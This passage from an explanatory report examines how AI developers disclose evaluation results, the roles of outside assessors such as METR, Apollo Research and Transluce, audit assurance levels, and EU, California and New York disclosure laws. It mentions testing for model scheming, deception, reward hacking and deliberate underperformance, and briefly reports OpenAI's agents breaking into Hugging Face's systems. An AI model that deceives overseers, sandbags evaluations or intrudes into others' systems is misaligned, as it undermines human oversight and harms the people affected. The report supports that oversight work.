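| Legal obligations | A report can reveal something the company must keep private | A report can meet a reporting duty |
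| Trust | Weak results put buyers off | Buyers are more willing to build on the model |

Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. A company might therefore test more carefully because it plans to publish, even if few people read what it publishes. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

Companies say they withhold information mostly to protect themselves from competitors. In the 2025 index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Google declined to disclose information on 30 questions and sometimes gave more specific reasons. For example, it said that figures for computing power, especially when combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it built its models.

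These reasons are more convincing for training methods than for evaluations. A rival learns little from the number of attempts our developer allowed per question. There are exceptions, such as the evidence on AI-assisted research that Anthropic had METR redact. A test may also reveal which abilities a company is working on.

Legal exposure is harder to assess, since companies have little reason to say they fear being sued. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because they help sales, while risk results could lead to lawsuits from people the model harms. The 2025 index fits this explanation, since three times as many companies published capability tests at release as published risk tests. But the same pattern would appear if risk tests were more expensive, or if companies thought the results might help attackers.

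Companies also fail to disclose for more mundane reasons. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) note in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, the index's previous edition, that a large developer may have to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing a piece of information. In many cases a developer seemed to have misunderstood the question. In others, only the companies deploying the model or their users had the information. The economic models treat silence as a choice, so they will overestimate how much companies are hiding if many omissions are unintentional.

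One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because it was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

### What a developer stands to gain

The best-supported benefit of disclosure is winning business customers. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than twice the average of the seven that also run a consumer app. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risk and wants evidence first.

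All four of those companies wrote their own reports for the index, a practice that tended to raise scores. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36. But Amazon scored 39, slightly less than Google, so the gap depends on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which may disclose more for reasons unrelated to their customers.

Customer pressure does not always lead to public disclosure. Several developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they share much more with customers than they can publish. A company that satisfies its largest buyers under a confidentiality agreement has less reason to publish, and smaller buyers and researchers don't benefit from what the large ones learn.

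The remaining gains are largely conjecture:

- **Insurance.** An insurer covering losses from a model's mistakes would want test results before setting a premium, and could charge less for models with better evidence. This is similar to Grossman's warranty, with the insurer taking the risk and doing the checking. But the insurer could ask for the results privately, as a large customer can.
- **Recruitment.** Researchers who care about safety may prefer to work for a company that publishes its tests. Pay, computing power and the quality of colleagues also differ between companies, so this would be difficult to measure.
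- **Influence over future rules.** A company that already publishes evaluations can offer its own format as a model for legislation. There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. Google's safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice identifies as a risk, and Wan and colleagues see this as a sign that the code is shaping what companies disclose.

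### What happens when someone asks

The 2024 index is the closest thing to a test of what gets AI companies to disclose more. The first edition, in October 2023, scored companies on information the researchers could find publicly. For the second, they asked 19 developers for a report covering all 100 questions, and 14 agreed. On average, each of the 14 published previously undisclosed information on 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to its score. During the process, AI21 Labs released its first model card for the model being scored.

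The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, but AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained one. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content.

There was no comparison group, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is notoriously difficult to say why companies change what they disclose. Some would probably have published more anyway. But the companies released much of the new information in reports written for the index, so being asked very likely made a difference. The request may have worked by making silence visible, as Milgrom's argument requires, because readers of a published table can see when a developer leaves blank a question that its competitors answered.

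The request produced mostly information that was easy to give. On data labour, for instance, much of the new disclosure came from companies stating that they used no outside workers. Disclosure on risks became rarer as the questions became more demanding:

| What the developer disclosed about risks in 2024 | Developers (out of 14) |
|---|---|
| A description of the risks | 12 |
| A demonstration of them | 8 |
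| An evaluation of unintentional harm | 5 |
| An evaluation of intentional harm | 4 |

Verrecchia's model roughly predicts this if disclosing evaluations costs more than disclosing descriptions. Fewer companies may also have run the evaluations.

The effect did not last. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports. Companies that engaged still responded to their draft scores by clarifying, correcting or adding to their answers on about 19 questions on average, and their scores rose by about ten points. Some of that rise came from correcting the researchers' mistakes rather than from new disclosure.

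### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 index, and the other five companies scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the ranking.

Wan and colleagues infer from the scores that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one. In the economic models, this would mean that buyers punish the worst disclosers but don't pay extra for the best. The scores fit this explanation, but the index doesn't test it directly.

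A simpler possibility is that the five are similar kinds of company. They can afford large legal and policy teams, and they did slightly better than other companies on subjects such as usage policies. They did considerably worse on how they build their models, which smaller companies are often more willing to discuss.

Wan and colleagues also considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, and they know of no evidence that it does. OpenAI and Anthropic, both members, received the same mark on 85 of the 100 questions, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88. Midjourney and xAI also matched on 88, mainly because both scored few points. Meta, a member, matched each of the other members on fewer than 70.

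### Buyers with bargaining power

As customers, governments can ask companies for evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the US government is one of the world's largest buyers, so its contract terms can set standards for a whole industry. Because a company can decline the contract, this approach also avoids the objection under US free speech law that the government is compelling companies to speak.

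Federal procurement began to move in this direction in 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, agreed to work with NIST's testing centre, then still called CAISI. The centre is to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real government work, and the two plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Separately, GSA published a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate an AI system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things.

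A right to test lets the government check the developer's figures itself instead of relying on them. It does much less for anyone else. The clause was only a draft, and its list of subjects reflects what this buyer wants to know. GSA did not answer FedScoop's question about whether it would publish the results.

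## Who checks that what companies disclose is true?

For most published results, only the company checks. If our developer announces that its model scored 83% on 100 science questions, it may have marked the answers wrongly or left out six other tests that went badly. Even if every figure is right, the developer may draw too strong a conclusion, such as that the model needs no extra safeguards. An outsider with the questions and access to the model can catch a marking error. Finding the missing tests requires access to the company's records, and judging the conclusion requires both that access and expertise that few people have.

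Some companies have begun to give outsiders more access. How far readers can rely on these outsiders depends mostly on who chose them, what they could see, whether they may publish, and who can cut their text. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does little to confirm that disclosed evaluation scores are true, because its auditors check procedures and not the scores themselves.

### Testers the developer invites

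Developers have long given a few outside testers early versions of their models. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, the areas they tested included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity.

The developer usually decides whether to publish outside testers' findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given the testers of its o3 model both early versions and the final candidates for release. The testers included the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models scheme against their developers. OpenAI said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI judges whether a finding meets those conditions, so it could leave out even a tester's most serious one.

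Some testers also publish their own evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involvement. Anyone can download these models' weights, so METR didn't need permission, but it could examine only what the companies had released.

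METR says it accepts no payment for this work and is funded by donations. It still depends on the goodwill of companies, which give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Other testers' funding is often unclear to readers, since the *Audit Cards* survey found that outside reports almost never explained who chose or paid the testers.

### Reading the private version

An outsider can also check a company's reasoning against documents the public hasn't seen. METR did this for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic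 to revise the public report to match.

The next risk report, in August, shows what this kind of access can reveal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

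The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, which was below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public statement was firmer than the internal one, and no outside testing of the model would have exposed the difference.

The reviewer's report can lose its evidence in the same way. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of AI-assisted research, and it redacted heavily. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

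In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. That safety concern is a better reason than most for withholding evidence, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and nobody outside can tell how much of the redacted material only the commercial reason would justify withholding.

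### METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR a standing presence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why. The company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it could help attackers or competitors. So it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong and who hold no equity in the company.

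*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered.

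METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
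- The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

"Independent evaluator" could therefore describe either METR or SecureBio. Readers should find out which tier an evaluator belonged to before giving weight to a favourable report, because an unfavourable one from the first tier might never appear.

These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

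### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose assignments are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The details below come mainly from the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
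|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, and no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
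| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's assignment bears most directly on what OpenAI discloses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as a review of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure a model is trained on). If Transluce found that a test missed most deception, readers could discount that test's reassuring scores in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, of how test results influence decisions to release a model.

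Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

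Stricter rules apply to what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken or disgruntled employee. But conversations are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, which will also be the hardest for Apollo to establish independently.

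OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a security flaw. But if the delay lasts past the assessed model's release, customers will have chosen the model without seeing the report.

Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may speak to and in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz points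 out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which he sees as an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They had worked closely on an earlier outside investigation, and Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI said it dismissed them over information sharing in an outside collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees more guarded with assessors.

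OpenAI responds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It is true that no standards exist yet, but that does not explain why OpenAI's terms are so much tighter than those Anthropic agreed with METR a month earlier.

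### Government testers

Government testers can get access that private testers rarely have. In May 2026 NIST's testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't lower the scores. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings.

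The centre has published few of these evaluations. The agreements are meant to help the government understand AI and to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and neither purpose requires telling the public anything. Secrecy is reasonable for a test of whether a model can help design a weapon. It is harder to justify withholding the fact that a developer's published score matched the government's own, because disclosing it would help readers of the developer's report without helping an attacker.

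The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not publish the text or the metrics. If a company announced that its model had met the framework, readers would not know which abilities the testers had measured or what result counted as good enough. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is loose, but it serves readers better because they can read its 72 outcomes.

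More is public about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. The Accord may therefore have had some effect already, though Altman had also made a stronger promise of his own.

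In July 2026 NIST began AITE, a programme of tests on hidden data. It addresses the narrower problem of contamination and of prompts tuned to the test questions. The tests also use the same procedure for every entrant, which makes scores easier to compare.

But a blind test can check only the abilities it covers, in the version of the model that the developer enters. It can't reveal the six tests our developer left out, or show whether its safeguards hold up in use. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also record the questions, so the organisers will need new ones for the next round. And NIST is not a regulator, so a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to take part.

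### How the arrangements compare

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Access | May it publish? | Who can cut the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without company involvement | The tester | The released model | Yes | Nobody outside |
| Testers invited before release | The developer | Early versions of the model | Depends on the agreement | The developer, in its own report |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams | Yes | Anthropic, in narrow categories |
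| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | With approval | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Yes, in two reports | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| CAISSI | The developer agrees to the testing | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | It has published little | Not public |

The only testers in the table whom no company chose also saw the least. Every arrangement that could uncover an unpublished test exists because the company agreed to it, and the company can presumably decline to renew it. Where a law requires an audit, the company loses that option, as the next section explains.

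### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes what a stronger system might look like. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only by staff, because testing one component in isolation can be misleading about the overall risk.

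Audits differ in how much certainty they provide, so the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice at the start of 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
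- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

At AAL-1, an auditor might rerun our developer's 100 questions and take its word on whether it had run other science tests. At AAL-2, the auditor might search the testing logs for any such tests. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor be confident that the developer had not kept a second set of logs elsewhere.

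On this scale, METR's position at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2. OpenAI's pilots are harder to classify. Apollo and METR see much internal data, but each examines a separate, limited question, and the attestation rule makes Apollo rely more on the company's word.

Each audit report would also state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held, because a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. This would partly solve the problem with METR's November assessment, where the fullest version of the evidence stayed with the company being assessed.

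The Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy non-profit, has proposed a clearinghouse, a central body that collects information and passes it on to those who need it. The obvious benefit for evaluations would be spotting conflicting results. Organisations that report the same metric for the same model and benchmark often disagree by more than five percent, and a body that received all their results and settings could ask why. It would still depend on what companies chose to send in, and it would need its own auditors or testers to determine which figure was right.

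### Too few people

The most immediate objection is that outside reviewers have too few staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared METR to the resident examiners at large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams of examiners.

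Some arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose a model did something seriously wrong in 100 out of a million sessions inside the company. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain no such case 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assessors would have to read about 30,000 sessions. At five minutes per session, six people reading 40 hours a week would need just over ten weeks.

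Assessors can save time by starting with sessions that the company's own monitors have flagged, but then they will miss whatever the monitors miss. They can also use AI to read the sessions. Three outside researchers did so after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

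Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors are scarce. They suggest accrediting them by tier and speciality, and letting organisations combine their expertise in one audit. They also want legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practice. For now the pool is so small that METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so some of the people recommending more audits work for organisations that would carry them out.

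### Money and secrets

If an AI company pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it, and the company can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and an AI company. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms (the PCAOB), with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

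METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but another remains because Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whom to invite. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

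Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms, and that a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on site under a non-disclosure agreement. These safeguards address access better than publication, because an auditor may need to cite a secret to justify a finding. Negotiators had trouble with this point in the autumn.

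Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the largest companies than for smaller ones. The proposal defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, which would include some developers with far less money than OpenAI. Its requirements are lighter for them than for the leaders, and it recommends automating audit procedures wherever possible. Governments could also require audits when they buy AI, and insurers could ask for them, which would give companies some return on the expense.

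### Is there anything to audit yet?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that auditing is the right place to start. An accountant can audit a company's accounts because rules define what the figures mean, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies make no structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on it.

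Her objection is strongest for broad conclusions such as "the risk is low" and much weaker for plain statements of fact, such as which version a developer tested, how many tests it ran and whether it published them all. An auditor with access to the logs could verify those facts today, and would find our developer's seven science tests. Auditors can also work without a company claim to verify. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, and METR has published proposals for studying a developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could do serious harm unnoticed.

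Cotra's concern about opaque judgement still applies to the published assessments. Researchers can't develop standards for measuring these risks from conclusions alone, and the assessors with the deepest access have so far had to leave out much of the evidence.

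## How do disclosure laws differ from voluntary frameworks?

Unlike a voluntary framework, a disclosure law requires companies to report and lets a public authority fine them if they don't. The laws that cover advanced AI models specify which companies must report and which risks the reports should cover, but rarely which tests to run or how to describe them. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

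### What the EU requires

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Only the training summary has to be public.

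The EU AI Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models. These are models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, grants a waiver. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents and to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, so they can't choose to skip testing.

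Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but the duties apply either way. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI companies, note that the Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they comply, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that these companies may get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

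OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluations. xAI signed only that chapter, while Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. Meta declined to sign the Code. A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, including Meta, according to Assodigitale's *Commissione europea avvia i controlli AI su trasparenza, copyright e sicurezza* (2026). That code does not commit its signatories to anything on evaluations.

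### What the Code asks of an evaluation

The Safety and Security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Evaluations of these risks must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose our developer tests whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus:

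- The test lacks internal validity if the model failed only because a software tool crashed, or succeeded only because the answers were in its training data.
- It lacks external validity if it consists of exam questions and the developer treats the score as a measure of help with laboratory work.
- It lacks reproducibility if the developer can't get a consistent result from the same inputs, code and conditions.

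The chapter also requires testers to draw out the model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Here the Code requires more than many companies had promised in their own safety frameworks.

Kodama and Chen list the resources the Code considers adequate for this testing, where the risk calls for them: access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning, a version with few safeguards if one exists, and enough staff and computing power. The Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days of access before release. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Several of these requirements concern access, but few of the reports in the *Audit Cards* survey included any information about it.

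The Code is also stricter than most voluntary frameworks about thresholds. In a passage quoted by METR, it requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A general promise to watch for dangerous capabilities would not meet this requirement.

None of this applies to the 100 science questions unless the developer uses them as evidence about one of the listed risks. Otherwise, the developer can announce the 83% in a blog post with as little detail as before.

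### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories write a safety framework and, for each new model, a Model Report, and send both to the AI Office. The Model Report explains why the company considers the release acceptable and describes its evaluations. It must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

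Samples let a regulator check the marking, but five samples can easily miss errors. The AI marker that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 2% of right ones would mismark about eight answers if the model answered 78 of 100 questions correctly. Five random samples would include at least one of those eight only about a third of the time.

The public gets much less information. Signatories to the Code publish a summary of the framework and Model Report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and signatories may remove commercially sensitive material. ISED presumes openness with exceptions, whereas the Code starts from a confidential report.

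Outsiders cannot always tell whether a signatory of the Code has complied. Mistral signed it but had published no safety framework by June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office, or it may have no model above the threshold that requires one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order corrections. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

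The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of this set, though a vice-president reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

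An information request must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, a power that no voluntary scheme gives anyone.

Some lawmakers want the AI Office to be more active. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

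### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started to. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

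A large developer must publish a framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. It must also follow the framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of these is a test result. Large developers must add summaries of four further things:

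- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took under the framework

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. An AI model would have to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It would have to do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes such as a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping human control. The definition excludes bias, privacy and everyday errors.

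Our developer might write: "We assessed biological risk with several benchmarks, and the model stayed below our threshold. One outside organisation took part." This arguably summarises the assessments, the results and the outside involvement, but it would earn very little credit on the STREAM checklist because it doesn't name a test, a score or a margin of error. The law encourages, but does not require, reports to match or exceed industry best practice.

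The rules on redactions improve on voluntary practice, where readers may not know that a report has left something out. A developer may cut text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally, which voluntary model reports usually leave out. Every three months, large developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot get these summaries through records requests.

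A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A company with revenue below $500 million must still publish and be truthful, but it faces no civil penalty under this law if it fails to.

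Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they added the good-faith exemption, simplified the disclosure requirements and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million.

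### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It is now closer to California's law but still differs markedly in places, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The thresholds, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements are nearly word for word the same. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows these differences:

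- A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California asks only how the company "approaches" it.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme.
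- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements.

The last of these could matter most for evaluations. If model reports are vague, the office could consider requiring more detail without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. California's law gives no agency a comparable power over transparency reports.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. It is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market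 (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could hardly avoid all three, and writing one report that satisfies the strictest law is probably easier than writing three.

### Voluntary frameworks and laws side by side

| | Reporting standards such as STREAM | Companies' own safety frameworks | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
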